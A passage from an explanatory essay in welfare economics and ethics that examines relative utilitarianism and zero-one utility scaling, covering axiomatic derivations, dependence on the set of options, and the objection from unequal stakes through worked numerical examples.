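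This is a good argument against square roots. Another is that any standard of equal claims must be consistent, and the square-root scale would require equal weights in the choice between the library and the car park and unequal weights in other choices involving the same two people. But a scale that triples Omar's utilities is also consistent. If Ruth's claim equals Omar's on that scale, the two claims remain equal when we mix the lotteries, because both shrink by the same proportion.

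So the second and third reasons support using some vNM utility for each person, but not scales of equal length. For equal length, Karni and Weymark rely on Robbins's ethical principle of equal capacity for satisfaction. They call all three of their defences contentious. They add that no other measure of strength seems able to yield relative utilitarianism from Harsanyi's axioms and this kind of impartiality. That is true, but it is a reason to adopt the measure only if we already want the rule. They don't say that their theorem is a compelling argument for using relative utilitarianism, and they mention the rule's sensitivity to added options as a drawback.

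### If welfare has its own scale

The premise is hardest to defend if there is a fact about how much each person's welfare changes. Suppose we could measure welfare in a common unit, and going from the worst option to the best would give Ruth 10 units and Omar 40. Karni and Weymark's axiom makes society indifferent between two lotteries when one is better for Ruth by 0.1 on the zero-one scale and the other is better for Omar by 0.1. Ruth would gain 1 unit of welfare from her preferred lottery, and Omar would gain 4 from his. A utilitarian who trusted the measurements would choose the lottery that Omar prefers.

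Karni and Weymark accept this. If such measurements exist, it is implausible that they would match the zero-one scale for everyone. Where they don't match, relative utilitarianism is based on how the observer has decided to count welfare, not on people's measured welfare.

The derivations might also stop giving the same result. Karni and Weymark cite a 1980 paper by Charles Blackorby, David Donaldson and Weymark about three of Harsanyi's arguments for utilitarianism, including the 1955 theorem and the one with the observer who could turn out to be anybody. If welfare has its own scale, these arguments can lead to different rankings of the same options, because each may transform that scale differently. The 1998 and 2024 derivations of relative utilitarianism descend from two of these arguments and give the same result because both use the zero-one scale, so their agreement is weak evidence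 that the scale is right.

Even if we can measure two people's gains and find them equal, one person may have a stronger claim. Karni and Weymark report an argument by R. Raschka that there are two possible reasons to favor one person in a two-person conflict. One person has more to gain, or one is worse off. Their axiom considers only the first. If Omar's life is much harder than Ruth's, someone might side with him even when their gains are the same. The axiom gives no importance to any difference in how well off they are, but unlike Karni's 1998 assumption, it doesn't imply that they are equally well off at the ends of their scales.

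In reply to the objection from measured welfare, Karni and Weymark say that following the measurements may not be morally attractive, because people who are capable of more well-being would then count for more. This reply is convincing if Omar's 40 units come from an unusual capacity to enjoy car parks, but less so if he can't walk far and needs to park near his doctor. He might then have four times as much to lose as Ruth without being any more capable of well-being.

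## Best and worst among which options?

The derivations of relative utilitarianism mostly take the set of options as given. Karni and Weymark start from one finite set and find each person's best and worst options in it. Dhillon and Mertens, in a passage that Gonczarowski and Segev quote, want the set to include "each person's best and worst alternative within the 'universal' set". The choice of set matters because adding one option can change a person's whole scale.

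In the example with three people and options *a*, *b* and *c*, *b* won by 1.9 to 1.8. We now add an option *d*, with a raw utility of 0 for persons 1 and 2 and 50 for person 3.

| | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1, raw | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Person 2, raw | 0 | 40 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Person 3, raw | 0 | 5 | 4 | 50 | 50 |
| Person 1, normalized | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
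| Person 2, normalized | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Person 3, normalized | 0 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum with *d* | 1 | 1 | **1.08** | 1 | |
| Sum without *d* | 1 | **1.9** | 1.8 | | |

The choice moves from *b* to *c*, although nobody has changed their mind about *a*, *b* or *c*, and *d* isn't chosen. Person 3's range is now ten times as long, so their preference for *b* over *c* shrinks from 0.2 to 0.02. Person 1 still prefers *b* by 0.5 and person 2 still prefers *c* by 0.6, so person 3's preference is now too small to give *b* the higher total. Any *d* worth more than 10 to person 3 would have had the same effect.

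### Options at the ends and options in the middle

A new option can do this only if it is better than someone's best option or worse than someone's worst. If *d* were worth 5, 50 and 3 to the three people, it would take third place with 1.6, and the other totals would stay the same. Such an option is comparable, since each person finds it as good as some lottery over the other options. An option outside people's ranges also leaves the order of the existing options unchanged if it stretches everyone's range in the same proportion.

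Under the Borda count, adding options in the middle of people's rankings can reverse the order of two others. If a first place is worth 2 points and a second place 1, the three people's rankings without *d* give *b* 4 points, *c* 3 and *a* 2. Suppose we add two options that person 1 ranks between *a* and *b*, person 2 between *c* and *b*, and person 3 between *c* and *a*. First place is then worth 4 points, and *c* overtakes *b* by 7 to 6. On the zero-one scale, these additions would leave *b* at 1.9 and *c* at 1.8. Adding *d* instead, which reversed the zero-one ranking, leaves *b* ahead of *c* under Borda.

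Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, quotes Amartya Sen on rules like Borda's. Sen wrote that many options may fall within a small interval, while a large interval may happen to contain none. Relative utilitarianism avoids this problem by measuring the gaps between options with lotteries, but it depends heavily on which options happen to be best and worst.

### Two ways to relax Arrow's conditions

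Peitler and Schlag separated two requirements in Arrow's framework, and both are relevant to such cases. Under their version of independence, society's ranking of the options on a menu can't depend on preferences about options outside it. Menu independence requires society to rank options the same way from menu to menu. Arrow assumed menu independence when he described a community that orders all the options "once for all" and then picks the highest one available.

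Peitler and Schlag also require society to have von Neumann–Morgenstern preferences, respect strong Pareto and treat people alike. No rule can meet all these conditions and fully satisfy both independence requirements, but they show that slightly relaxing either requirement leaves exactly one rule.

If we keep independence but weaken menu independence so that it applies only when the options we remove are comparable to those that remain, society must rank options by the sum of utilities scaled over the menu. Suppose instead that we keep menu independence and weaken independence. A change in people's preferences about an option outside the menu may now make a difference, unless the option is comparable to the other possible options both before and after the change. Society must then scale utilities over the whole setting, which includes every possible option, whether or not it is feasible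 now.

Option *d* shows what each rule gives up. The table lists the option chosen under each rule when *a*, *b* and *c* are feasible and *d* is at least possible.

| | Scaling by the menu | Scaling by the setting |
|---|---|---|
| *d* is not on the menu | *b* | *c* |
| *d* joins the menu | *c* | *c* |
| *d* is not on the menu, and person 3 now values it at only 5 | *b* | *b* |

If we scale by the menu, the choice changes when *d* becomes feasible, whereas scaling by the setting makes it change when person 3 loses interest in an infeasible option.

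Weakening menu independence helps only because Peitler and Schlag's independence condition lets society use preferences about all the options on the menu. *Internal Consistency of Choice* (Sen 1993) dropped menu independence entirely, but Arrow's impossibility remained when Sen required the ranking of each pair to depend only on preferences between those two options.

### How the proof gets equal weights

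Both proofs use options that are best for one person and worst for everyone else, which Peitler and Schlag call polar. In the example with four options, *a* is polar for person 1 and *d* is polar for person 3. If we add an option *f* worth 0, 100 and 0 to persons 1, 2 and 3, person 2 also has a polar option.

Suppose the menu contains only *a*, *d* and *f*, and the planner finds *a* at least as good as *f*. If persons 1 and 2 swapped preferences, the planner would still have to find *a* at least as good as *f*, by anonymity. But *a* would now be person 2's favorite and *f* person 1's, so this would be the original situation with *a* and *f* exchanged. If the options' names don't matter, the planner must therefore also find *f* at least as good as *a* in the original situation, and so is indifferent between them. The same argument applies to every other pair.

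Peitler and Schlag don't assume that the options' names are irrelevant. Instead, they add exact copies of the two options to the menu, remove the originals, and change people's preferences about the originals while those are off the menu. Then they bring the originals back and remove the copies. The axioms guarantee that none of these steps changes the planner's ranking.

When *b* and *c* return to the menu, the planner remains indifferent among *a*, *d* and *f*, because *b* and *c* are both comparable to the polar options. By Harsanyi's theorem, the planner ranks options by a weighted sum of people's utilities. The sum for *a* is person 1's weight, the sum for *f* is person 2's, and the sum for *d* is person 3's. The three weights are therefore equal, and they stay equal when *f* leaves the menu. If a menu has no polar options, we can suppose that some options outside it are polar, because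 by independence people's preferences about those options make no difference. The theorem about the setting has nearly the same proof. By menu independence, it is enough to rank all the possible options at once, and then the menu and the setting are the same.

For *n* people, the setting must have at least 2*n* + 4 options, enough to include the polar options and the copies. The menu can have as few as two. If the setting has 2*n* options or fewer, every option might be one person's only best or only worst. In that case no option is comparable, so the weakened axioms never apply. For such cases, Peitler and Schlag construct a rule that satisfies all the axioms but weights each person by the sum of their normalized utilities, so people who like more of the options count for more. For three people, their results don't cover settings with 7, 8 or 9 options.

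### Infeasible options as evidence

The argument for scaling by the setting starts from a case by Pearce. Five kindergarten children face two options, and four of them prefer *x* to *y*. Knowing only this, Pearce would choose *x*. He then learns that the four children get 1,001 toys under *x* and 1,000 under *y*, while the fifth has a fatal illness that will be treated only under *y*. He now chooses *y*, although no child's ranking has changed.

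If we scale by the menu, *x* wins by 4 to 1, because with two options the rule is majority voting. Peitler and Schlag therefore add, for each of the first four children, a possible option in which that child dies and all the others get 1,001 toys. Every child's scale now runs from death to 1,001 toys, so a single toy barely changes a child's score. Option *y* gets almost 5 points and *x* gets 4.

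Infeasible options can therefore show how much is at stake, but the result depends on which misfortunes the planner thinks to include. If the planner included further misfortunes for the fifth child and none for the others, the first four children's scales would still cover only the difference one toy makes, and *x* would win.

Pearce's own complaint was more general. His case is meant to show that rankings alone give too little information. It has only two options, so Arrow's independence condition holds trivially. Pearce argues against that condition separately, using a sympathetic observer who learns only how people rank the options and treats these rankings as clues to what each option would be like for them. If the observer is rational, treats people alike and sides with them when they all agree, Arrow's theorem implies that the observer must violate independence. Pearce concludes that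 the information excluded by independence is always useful.

Pearce applies this to Arrow's example of a candidate who dies after an election. Arrow wanted to cross the dead candidate's name off every ballot and count again. Pearce replies that the dead candidate can still be relevant as information, though no longer as a candidate. He also thinks that if a losing candidate dies, the winner should stay the winner. Scaling by the menu fails this test, because if *d* drops out after losing to *c*, the winner changes to *b*.

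The judgment of Solomon, an example Pearce credits to the economist Piotr Dworczak, shows that useful information can still be misused. Two women each claim to be a baby's mother, and Solomon proposes cutting the baby in half. One woman would rather give up the baby than see it die, and the other would rather see it die than let her rival have it. Solomon gives the baby to the first woman. On the zero-one scale, that outcome gets 1 from her and 0 from her rival. Giving the baby to the rival gets 1 from the rival and something above 0 from the first woman, so relative utilitarianism favors the rival. Solomon used the option of cutting the baby in half to find out who the mother was, whereas relative utilitarianism uses it only to measure how strong each woman's preference is. So one can agree with Pearce that options outside the menu are informative without accepting that they should set everyone's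 scale.

### Should the menu matter?

Peitler and Schlag support weakening menu independence with a case from Sen. A guest at a dinner table can take the last apple from the basket or take nothing, and politely takes nothing. If there had been a second apple, the guest would have taken one. Adding an option would reverse the guest's choice between the apple and nothing, yet neither choice is unreasonable. Sen concludes that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without knowing the aims or norms behind them.

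The guest's preferences needn't depend on the menu, though. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, explain the behavior with a fixed preference for an apple over nothing and a norm against taking the last one. They also discuss another of Sen's cases, in which someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but would stay home if the acquaintance also offered cocaine. The invitee learns from the menu what kind of house it is, so "tea" no longer describes the same outcome. Once we describe the outcomes properly, neither case requires a preference that changes with the menu.

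Sen's apples are also a poor argument for Peitler and Schlag's rule. If everyone is indifferent between the two apples, the second is comparable under their weakened axiom, which then requires society to rank the first apple against taking nothing in the same way whether or not the second is there. Scaling by the menu allows for rankings to change when an added option is someone's new best or worst, and an exact copy of the first apple is neither.

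A better reason to use the menu is that some decisions are about sharing what is available. In bargaining, the outcome of failed talks can serve as everyone's zero, and Peitler and Schlag think a fair compromise shouldn't depend on options that at least one party would never accept. They also recommend using the menu when we don't know what people think of anything outside it.

Scaling by the menu can go badly wrong over a series of decisions. Suppose a government always chooses between its current policy and one alternative. With only two options on each menu, scaling by the menu makes it follow the majority every time. If its citizens have the preferences in Arrow's example of a majority cycle, it could start with disarmament, switch to hot war, then to cold war, and back to disarmament, with a majority supporting each change. Scaling by the setting would give it a single ranking of the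 three policies and prevent the cycle. Peitler and Schlag recommend scaling by the setting for policymaking partly because policymakers often face one yes-or-no decision after another.

### Student discounts

Peitler and Schlag illustrate the setting by asking whether a monopolist should be allowed to charge students and adults different prices. At a price of *p* dollars, students buy 2,000 − 50*p* units in total and adults buy 7,000 − 100*p*. Production costs nothing. With separate prices, the firm charges students $20 and adults $35, and with a single price it charges everyone $30.

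Economists usually compare such policies by consumer surplus, which is how much more buyers were willing to pay than they did pay. For the zero-one scale, the options are all prices from the cost of production upward. A person's worst option is a price at which they buy nothing, and their best is a price of zero.

| | Students | Adults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus, separate prices | $10,000 | $61,250 | $71,250 |
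| Surplus, single price | $2,500 | $80,000 | **$82,500** |
| Surplus at a price of zero | $40,000 | $245,000 | |
| Normalized, separate prices | 0.25 | 0.25 | **0.50** |
| Normalized, single price | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

Consumer surplus is higher under the single price. The normalized totals, which count one student and one adult, are higher under separate prices. With groups of different sizes, separate prices still have the higher total as long as students are more than about 29% of the buyers. If we instead scaled utilities using only these two policies, each group would assign 1 to the policy it prefers and 0 to the other, so the policies would tie when the groups are the same size.

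The usual defense of consumer surplus is that the winners could compensate the losers. If adults paid students between $7,500 and $18,750, both groups would be better off with the single price. But such payments rarely happen, and without them the single price leaves students worse off. Consumer surplus also depends on measuring everything in money. Suppose Ruth would pay $3 for an apple, Omar would pay 50 cents, and we can give either an apple to Ruth or $2 to Omar. Ruth gains more if we measure in dollars ($3 against $2), but Omar gains more if we measure in apples (four against one). Peitler and Schlag use a similar example to show that consumer surplus isn't neutral between goods.

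Scaling by the setting avoids this problem, but the answer then depends on which prices count as possible. If the policymaker ruled out prices below $20 as unrealistic, separate prices would rank higher whenever students were more than about 17% of the buyers. This is a large change, even though neither policy would lead to prices below $20.

### Leaving out inefficient options

Gonczarowski and Segev derive a scale that covers only the Pareto frontier, so inefficient options have no effect. They point out that Arrow called zero-one scaling "extremely unsatisfactory" for lacking this property. In Arrow's example, removing *z* changed the winner from *y* to *x*, but on their scale *x* wins with or without *z*.

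The two scales come from nearly the same axioms. Under Gonczarowski and Segev's version of independence, removing options doesn't change the differences between the remaining totals, as long as each person's best option and their worst option on the frontier remain as good as before. If we replace "worst option on the frontier" with "worst option", the same kind of proof leads to relative utilitarianism. This version works for any number of options, so it also covers the small examples that Peitler and Schlag's theorems don't.

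Ignoring *z* makes the ranking more stable but discards information about how strongly people prefer *x* or *y*. Two of Arrow's three people valued *y* at 0.9 and *x* at 1, so on a scale that includes *z* they hardly minded which of the two they got, while the third person minded a good deal. The loss is more serious in the kindergarten example. Suppose the only other option is that all five children die. That option is inefficient, so on the frontier the first four children's scales again cover a single toy, and *x* wins by 4 to 1. If the options instead include Peitler and Schlag's four separate deaths, those are on the frontier because each is ideal for the children who survive, and *y* wins. It is hard to see why the fifth child's treatment should depend on whether the planner considers the other children dying together or separately.

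Measuring ranges on the frontier also doesn't prevent the reversal from *b* to *c*. Option *d* is efficient because it is person 3's favorite. In this example everyone's range on the frontier equals their full range, both with and without *d*, so the two scales give the same totals in each case.

### When there is no best option

If people always prefer more income and income has no upper limit, nobody has a best option. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021), in *Fair Utilitarianism*, count this among the problems with the zero-one scale. One could set a cap on income, but then the cap determines how much each person counts.

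Suppose Ruth and Omar each earn $10,000. Ruth's utility equals her income. Omar is more cautious, and his utility is the square root of his income. We scale each person's utility to be 0 at zero income and 1 at the income cap, then compare how much an extra dollar would add to total utility if it went to Omar or to Ruth.

| Highest income counted | Omar's extra dollar relative to Ruth's |
|---|---|
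| $10,000 | 0.5 |
| $40,000 | 1 |
| $1 million | 5 |
| $1 trillion | 5,000 |

The ratio keeps growing as the cap rises, so there is no limiting answer for unlimited incomes. Peitler and Schlag extend their theorems to infinite sets of options, but only for people who have a best and a worst option in the setting. Even then, the menu may lack a best option. For example, if it contains every share of a cake smaller than the whole, no share is the largest, so Peitler and Schlag assign 1 to the value that the shares approach.

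Where the setting has no natural limits, Peitler and Schlag suggest taking the best and worst options from the menu. In one application, a person has to spread a fixed sum over a lifetime and treats their self in each period as a separate person. Each self's best option is then the best one the sum allows. The resulting advice is to consume more later in life, because earlier selves look forward to later consumption, while later selves are assumed not to care about the past. Peitler and Schlag leave open whether that assumption is plausible.

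Fleurbaey and Zuber choose each person's scale so that an extra dollar at the poverty line adds the same utility for everyone, instead of using a best and a worst option. If the line is at $10,000, the ratio in the table is always 1, whatever other incomes are possible. If everyone is averse to risk, an extra dollar is worth more to anybody below the line than to anybody above it.

They compare this with a proposal by the legal scholar Matthew Adler to put the worst option at 0 and the poverty line at 1. A very cautious person's utility rises steeply at low incomes and is almost flat near the poverty line. On Adler's scale, a very cautious person just below the line could therefore have a weaker claim to an extra dollar than a less cautious person just above it.

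Clifford Hildreth's two reference conditions from 1953 were also meant to keep the scale fixed when new options appear. Moving two such reference points close together gives Fleurbaey and Zuber's proposal. Their proposal requires a poverty line and outcomes that we can measure in a single good such as money, so it is useful for taxes and insurance but not for choosing among the library, the park and the car park.

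### Who chooses the set?

Someone who can choose the options used for scaling can also choose the winner. Suppose only *a*, *b* and *c* are feasible, but the planner may add one imaginary option to the setting:

| Option added | *a* | *b* | *c* | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1.9 | 1.8 | *b* |
| worth 0, 0 and 50 | 1 | 1 | 1.08 | *c* |
| worth 0, 1,000 and 50 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.18 | *a* |

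With enough imaginable options, the planner can produce almost any ratio of weights. As Gonczarowski and Segev note, the Pareto frontier consists of exactly those options that have the highest sum for some choice of everyone's utilities. So the planner could justify practically any efficient option, and the weights would again be undetermined, as Harsanyi left them.

Peitler and Schlag see this danger and advise planners to use either the menu or the whole setting, never a set made up for the occasion. They criticize a theory of choice under uncertainty for the same reason, because it lets the planner supply a reference set of outcomes. Their advice helps, but whoever controls the agenda can still put *d* on the menu with no intention of choosing it. The setting is harder to manipulate this way but also harder to define. Prices can't sensibly go below cost, but there is no obvious limit to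 what a town could build on an empty plot.

If every decision used Dhillon and Mertens's universal set, no one could tailor the set of options. But if everyone's scale ran from the worst life imaginable to the best, the choice between a library and a car park would take up a tiny part of it. Ruth might have to say whether the highest risk of the worst life she would accept to get the library is one in a million or two in a million. Answering two in a million would give her twice as much influence, but hardly anyone could reliably tell the two risks apart.

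A town could instead list the projects it might consider over the next ten years, before knowing which will come up, and use that list to scale everyone's utilities throughout. People could give sensible answers about real projects, and nobody could adjust the list to suit a particular decision. But people would have plenty to argue about when drawing it up, since adding a project that only Omar finds terrible would reduce his influence on every other decision.

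## Does the rule give equal say to people with unequal stakes?

Even if everyone agrees on the list of options, it may be wrong to give every person's scale the same length. The most common objection to relative utilitarianism is that some people have far more at stake than others. Written out as an argument, it goes like this:

1. One person's gain in welfare can be larger than another's.
2. For some sets of options, the difference in welfare between best and worst is much larger for some people than for others.
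3. When people's interests conflict, larger gains should count for more than smaller ones.
4. Relative utilitarianism counts the step from worst to best the same for everyone. It therefore gives too little weight to people with more at stake, and it can choose the wrong option.

Greaves and Lederman's *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (2016) takes it as a fact that gains differ in size. When a donor gives $5 to the Against Malaria Foundation and a child gets a mosquito net, the donor loses far less than the child can expect to gain, which is why the donor gives. Their *Aggregating extended preferences* (2016) gives an example of unequal ranges, in which Kate's well-being may depend far more on the flavor of her ice cream than John's does on the flavor of his. If flavors are the only options, the zero-one rule treats their stakes as equal.

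The same mistake can do serious harm when more is at stake than ice cream. Suppose Ruth, Pia and Omar share a house, and during a power cut their small generator can run either the television or Omar's ventilator. Omar will die without the ventilator. Ruth and Pia want to watch a film, and we'll assume, implausibly, that each cares only about her own evening.

| | Ruth | Pia | Omar | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
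| Welfare, television | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Welfare, ventilator | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | **1,000** |
| Normalized, television | 1 | 1 | 0 | **2** |
| Normalized, ventilator | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The television wins by 2 to 1. It would still win if Omar's 1,000 were a million, because with two options the rule is majority voting. Dividing by each person's standard deviation, or by the sum of their normalized utilities, wouldn't change the result, because those methods also give all three people equal weight here.

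Adding options can change the result, as it did when Peitler and Schlag extended Pearce's kindergarten example. Greaves and Lederman call a scale "narrow" if it covers only the options at hand and "broad" if it covers all conceivable options. They think the unequal-stakes objection clearly works against narrow scales. They are less sure that it works against broad ones, since it isn't obvious that getting the best conceivable outcome instead of the worst matters more to some people than to others. Anyone who thinks it does still has a reason to reject the rule.

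### Two kinds of intensity

Relative utilitarianism does take some account of how strongly people feel. Let *c* be a person's range in a common unit of welfare, and let *v* be their normalized utility. Moving from option *y* to option *x* then changes the person's welfare by

*c* × (*v*(*x*) − *v*(*y*)).

The bracket measures how strongly the person prefers an option relative to their others, and *c* measures how much the whole scale matters to them. Relative utilitarianism keeps the bracket and sets everyone's *c* to 1.

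Suppose the residents of an apartment building can pay for a roof garden or a wheelchair ramp, and each resident's best and worst options are among a few other projects. Ruth prefers the garden to the ramp by 8 units of welfare, and her best and worst options are 10 units apart. Omar prefers the ramp by 30 units, and his best and worst options are 100 units apart. The rule divides each preference by that person's range, so Ruth's counts as 0.8 and Omar's as 0.3. The garden therefore gets a higher total than the ramp, even though Omar would gain almost four times as much from the ramp as Ruth would from the garden.

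If Ruth preferred the garden by only 2 units, her preference would count as 0.2 and the ramp would win. But if all her gains and losses shrank to a hundredth of their size, her scores would stay the same. The rule therefore counts how strongly she prefers the garden relative to her other options, but not how much she has at stake overall. People who like the rule because, unlike majority voting, it counts intensity may have wanted it to count both.

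### How one fear can cost a person their influence

Person 3's influence over the choice between *b* and *c* fell to a tenth when option *d* became their new favorite. Adding an option that someone dreads has the same effect. Suppose the town adds a waste depot to its possible projects, and Omar dreads it. If his utility is 0 for the library and 1 for the car park, it is −*D* for the depot, where *D* is large. His range is now 1 + *D*, so his preference for the car park over the library counts for only 1/(1 + *D*).

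This fraction is also the highest risk of the depot that Omar would accept to get the car park instead of the library. If he would accept at most a 1% risk, his preference counts for 0.01. Ruth prefers the library to the car park and thinks the depot would be no worse than the car park, so her preference still counts for 1. Ninety-nine people with Omar's preferences would lose to her by 0.99 to 1.

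Omar cares little about the car park compared with the depot, and a defender could use this to justify the result. But it doesn't follow that he cares less about the car park than Ruth cares about the library. If he became afraid while his interest in parking stayed the same, the car park would do him as much good as before, but the rule would now understate that good by a factor of 100.

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2020) makes a similar point using moral theories instead of people. Someone who is unsure which theory is right gives each a probability and has to compare how much is at stake according to each. In the paper's example, Sophie has 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism on which value ranges from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy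 lives. A murderer comes to the door, and she can save her family by lying.

On zero-one scales, the lie is as bad under the ban as condemning ten billion people to agony is under utilitarianism. Sophie should therefore tell the truth even if her credence in the ban is only one in 100 million. If a life of agony is as bad as a happy life is good, saving four relatives moves the utilitarian scale by about 4 parts in 20 billion, and the ban outweighs that by 50 to 1 even at that credence.

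Under the ban, nearly every option is at one of two levels, so almost any choice between the levels spans the full scale. Under utilitarianism, ordinary options are close together and only rare extremes are near the ends of the scale. Ruth and Omar differ in the same way in the depot example. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer to divide utilities by their standard deviation, which reduces the problem without removing it. Suppose there are 100 options, of which Omar puts 50 at 1, 49 at 0 and the depot at −99, while Ruth puts half at 1 and half at 0. In a choice between a 1 and a 0, Omar would have about 5% of Ruth's influence, compared with 1% under the zero-one rule.

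### Does preference satisfaction require equal ranges?

The objection assumes that welfare has a size that a person's preferences over lotteries don't reveal. Some people reject this assumption because they think welfare is just the satisfaction of preferences. Hausman (1995) argued in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that anyone who takes this theory literally has to accept the zero-one rule. An AI-written summary that Hausman has called accurate sets out the reasoning.

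On this theory, people are well off to the extent that the world is as they prefer, whether or not they feel satisfied. A utility number is only an index of how high an outcome is in someone's ranking. Rankings alone let us compare only three positions between people: the top, the bottom and somewhere in the middle. Counting the options above and below an outcome doesn't help, because what counts as one option is arbitrary and lotteries add infinitely many. But if people have vNM utilities with upper and lower limits, we can say how far up their own scale each person is.

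Suppose Ira and Jill are both at the bottom of their scales. Neither has any of what they want, so Hausman thinks nothing is left that could make Jill worse off than Ira. To call her worse off, we would have to bring in something other than the satisfaction of preferences.

Hausman supports this with a case in which Jill's preferences change until they are identical to Ira's, while her welfare, considered on its own, stays the same. She and Ira must then be equally well off. If she had been worse off than Ira before, her welfare would have both changed and stayed the same, which is impossible. People at the bottom must therefore be equally well off, and by the same reasoning so must people at the top.

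Hausman's argument has no premise about fairness, so it would answer Sen's complaint that equalizing people's averages is no less symmetrical than equalizing their maximums. If Hausman is right, only one of these scales measures how satisfied people's preferences are. The scale has to cover everything a person has conceived of, not just the feasible options. Hausman accepts the strange consequence that people who are good at imagining bliss come out worse off, because their actual lives are lower on their scales, while people who are good at imagining misery come out better off.

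But Hausman doesn't recommend the rule. James Griffin, Peter Hammond, Rawls and Sen had all objected to it, sharing the intuition that two people at the same point on their scales needn't be equally well off. Hausman agrees, and concludes that welfare can't be the satisfaction of preferences. His argument therefore supports relative utilitarianism at most on the condition that welfare is preference satisfaction, which he rejects.

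Even the conditional may be too strong. Hausman has a good case that two people at the top of their scales are equally satisfied, but only in the sense that a full thimble and a full bucket are equally full, though the bucket holds more water. Adding up welfare requires knowing how much each person has, and the argument shows only what proportion of their own maximum each has reached.

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord reject Hausman's claim that the zero-one rule is the only way to make comparisons, pointing to others, such as dividing by the standard deviation. This shows that we can build other scales, but not that they measure how satisfied people are. Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons: A Critical Note* (1996), argues that Hausman's case for the zero-one rule fails. Weintraub adds that requiring a tenable theory of welfare to allow ethically acceptable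 comparisons would also undermine other plausible theories of the good.

Greaves and Lederman suggest that how strongly someone prefers one thing to another may be a basic fact that can be compared between people. We do say that one child wants an extra scoop of ice cream more than another child does. If there are such facts, someone who identifies welfare with preference satisfaction can accept that the range of welfare differs between people. They say that this view needs much more work, but they think it is as promising as deriving comparisons from the structure of each person's preferences.

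Sevilla (2009), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence*, criticizes a version of Hausman's argument that uses only people's choices. Suppose John and another person each have the option they would choose over everything else, but John is depressed and the other person is happy. If only choices matter, they are equally well off. Replying that John can't be depressed if he has his favorite option requires a claim about how choices relate to feelings, and the point of using only choices was to avoid having to know what people feel. Sevilla concludes that welfare depends partly on how people evaluate their own lives, which their choices don't determine.

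### Equal capacity as an ethical postulate

Under Robbins's ethical principle of equal capacity, which Karni and Weymark follow, someone can accept that Ruth gets more out of life than Omar and still give them equal weight. The principle rejects the premise that larger gains should always count for more.

In some cases, there is a good reason not to give people with stronger preferences more say. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord mention the "utility monster", a person with such strong preferences that a simple sum of welfare would let them decide nearly everything. One might scale down that person's preferences out of fairness, without denying how strong they are.

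But people with equal capacities can have unequal stakes, as when Omar needs to park near his doctor. Even if he, Ruth and Pia have equal capacities, he has the most at stake when they decide how to use the generator. Robbins's postulate then supports running the ventilator and counts against relative utilitarianism with a narrow scale.

The postulate supports equal ranges only if the list of options covers roughly the best and worst that could happen to each person. A town's list of building projects doesn't, so we could give everyone equal ranges over it only by also assuming that the projects matter about equally to everyone, a factual claim that could easily be false.

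It is also unclear whose capacities we should treat as equal. In the discussion below the summary of Hausman's article, one commenter objects that the zero-one rule would count a bacterium's move from its worst state to its best as much as a human's. Another replies that this follows only if bacteria have morally relevant preferences, but accepts that humans and other animals would probably get the same weight. Few people would extend equal capacity that far. If differences in capacity matter between species, the reason for ignoring them among humans must concern how humans should treat each other.

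### Measuring welfare or dividing influence

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord distinguish three purposes a common scale could have. It could represent how people's welfare really compares. It could be a fair way to weight people even though it doesn't match how their welfare really compares. Or, if there is no fact about how their welfare compares, it could just help them reach an equitable agreement.

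The zero-one scale has serious problems as a claim about welfare. A narrow scale implies that Omar's life matters to him exactly as much as a film matters to Ruth, which is false. It also makes the size of a benefit depend on the list of options, although adding a depot to the list doesn't change how much good the library would do Ruth. A broad scale avoids the first problem if people's full ranges are equal, but nobody has shown that they are. Greaves and Lederman also doubt that "all possible options" has precise enough boundaries to fix such a scale.

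If the scale is a way to divide influence, it doesn't need to match people's welfare. Elections give everyone one vote, although the result matters more to some people than to others. It is also less strange for influence to depend on the list of options, since the list determines what people have influence over. The objection then becomes that equal influence is sometimes unfair, which is convincing when a life is at stake but much less so when a town chooses between a library and a park.

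Sen's complaint is harder to answer on this reading, because we need a reason to think that equal influence means equal ranges. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord try to make equal influence precise. Someone who gives every option the same number has no influence on the ranking, so we can measure a person's influence by the distance between their list of utilities and the nearest list in which all the numbers are the same.

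Which normalization gives people equal say depends on how we measure the distance between a person's utilities and the nearest uniform list, which assigns every option the same utility. For ordinary straight-line distance, that list repeats the person's average utility. The squared distance is the sum of the squared deviations from that average, so equal say means equal standard deviations. If distance is instead the largest difference for any single option, the nearest uniform list repeats the midpoint between the person's highest and lowest utilities. The distance is then half the range, so equal say means equal ranges, as under the zero-one rule.

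Equal ranges give everyone the same maximum influence, in the choice they care about most, while equal standard deviations give everyone the same typical influence over pairs of options picked at random. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord tentatively favor the standard deviation, partly because it also follows from a different way of making equal say precise. Omar's fear of the depot shows why typical influence matters. Under equal ranges, he would have his full say if the town had to choose between the depot and the car park, but if that choice never comes up, he has almost no say in anything.

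The objection from unequal stakes assumes that there are facts about how people's welfare compares. It is very hard to believe that there is no fact about whether Omar has more at stake than Ruth when they decide how to use the generator. More plausibly, comparisons are clear in extreme cases and indeterminate in many ordinary ones. Relative utilitarianism could then be a reasonable rule for the ordinary cases, with some other protection for people who have an exceptional amount to lose.

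### How much welfare can equal ranges lose?

If people's true ranges are similar, treating them as equal can't do much harm. To quantify this, we can measure true welfare in a common unit, with everyone's worst option set at 0. Person *i*'s range is *c*ᵢ, so option *x* gives them *c*ᵢ*v*ᵢ(*x*). Suppose the widest range is at most *k* times the narrowest, so all ranges lie between some amount *m* and *km*.

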